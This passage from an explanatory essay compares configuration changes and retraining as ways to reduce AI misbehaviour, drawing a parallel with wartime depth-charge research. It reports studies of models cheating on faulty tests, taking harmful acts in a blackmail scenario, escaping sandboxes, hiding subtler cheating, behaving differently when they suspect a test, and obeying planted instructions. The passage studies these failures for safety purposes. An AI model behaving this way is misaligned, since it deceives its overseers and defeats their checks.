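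Retraining is also becoming quicker. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods reduced all ten on tests the agents had not seen, without a significant loss on checks of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Some failures remained far from cured. In two runs on sycophancy, their methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

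Anthropic also tests whether its models escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain a model's actions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. But a new release changes many things at once, so this result cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

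Training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Gomez cites Denison and colleagues (2024), who found that training models against easy ways of cheating led them to develop subtler ones. Counting only the easy ones would have made the training look successful.

### Effect, speed and cost

| Change | Kind | What researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 told to stop at faulty tests | Configuration | Cheating on short problems | 92% | 1% |
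| GPT-5 given a way to stop | Configuration | Cheating on larger tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Eight models given a reporting tool and policy | Configuration | Cheating | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Ten models given a reporting channel | Configuration | Harmful acts in a blackmail scenario | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.6 given safeguards | Configuration | Breaches within 200 attacks | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4 trained to resist temptation | Training | Harmful acts in three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
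| Sonnet 4 trained with reasons as well | Training | Harmful acts in three scenarios | 22% | 3% |
| Mythos Preview in place of Opus 4.6 | New model | Successful single attacks | 17.8% | 0.43% |

Neither approach is consistently better. Configuration changes did best when the model faced an awkward task and needed an acceptable way out of it. They did worst against an attacker who could keep trying, though only one comparison in the table covers that case.

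Changing a model's instructions is usually faster than retraining it. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and in some areas of child safety. It had largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and it was working on them in training for future releases.

The difference in speed between changing a deployment and retraining a model is smaller than the wartime difference between issuing an order and building an aircraft. Each training method in the experiment by Chen and colleagues took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour each to run, so a team of five working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, excluding the processors. In another trial, one of these researchers spent about 60 hours improving a much larger model, an early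 version of Claude Opus 4.8, with about 2,400 examples. The result scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. These times exclude the testing a company would need to do before releasing a retrained model.

A configuration change can also add to the cost of every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. Runs with Gomez's single sentence against cheating cost 16.6% more than runs with the combination of tool and policy, and the sentence worked less well.

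A developer can in principle reverse either kind of change, by deleting an instruction or restoring a saved copy of the old parameters. It is harder to tell that a change needs reversing after retraining, because training against one failure can make another worse. For that reason, Chen and colleagues rejected any method for the larger model that significantly worsened any of the ten failures or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

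### How far the wartime comparison holds

Gringras borrowed blinding and tests of equivalence from clinical trials, Gomez drew on research into preventing crime by changing the situations in which people might commit it, and Srinivasan and colleagues drew on studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. The comparison with Coastal Command is an inference from reading their results alongside the wartime ones, and none of these experiments tested it.

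Much of the comparison with the depth-charge work holds. "Pass all tests" is a sensible instruction until a test is wrong, just as 100 feet was a sensible depth setting for the average U-boat. Dividing a program among eight specialists also sounds efficient, but the harm appeared only when someone compared the team with a single agent. In both cases people had adopted a default without measuring its effect on the outcome that mattered, and a simple change recovered much of the loss.

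The limits are similar too. The bomb that broke four light bulbs in HMS Snapper would not have sunk her however well the crew had aimed it, and the safeguards around Opus 4.6 could not make up for how readily the model obeyed planted instructions. Gains from better use also run out, as they did for Coastal Command. Gomez's combination cannot further reduce cheating in the six models that have already stopped cheating in her tests. But new models arrive every few months and may respond differently, so researchers still have to test configurations after those gains run out.

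The comparison is weaker where the model can recognise a test. When Chen and colleagues had the early version of Opus 4.8 retrained, they also rejected any method that made it more aware of being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, new instructions and retraining may both look more effective than they are. Practice attacks on friendly submarines had a related weakness, but the analysts could check them against attacks on real U-boats, whose captains had no reason to think they were in a trial.

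Customers can also leave out a setting. Anthropic found in July 2026 that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. It reported a similar improvement for its later model, Mythos 5.1. Businesses that build products on a model write their own instructions and may omit these. Coastal Command's crews were sometimes slow to follow an order, but they had no reason to want the old depth setting back. Training has an advantage here because its effects stay with the model wherever it is deployed, although anyone who has the parameters can retrain it.

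The hardest difference to overcome is that nobody has a reliable count of how often models cheat in ordinary use. After the war, the Allies could compare their claimed sinkings with a German list of lost U-boats. ImpossibleBench also provides an exact count of cheating, because its tasks cannot be passed honestly. A company can count the complaints it receives and the incidents its monitors detect, but neither total includes a shortcut that a model never mentions and no user notices.
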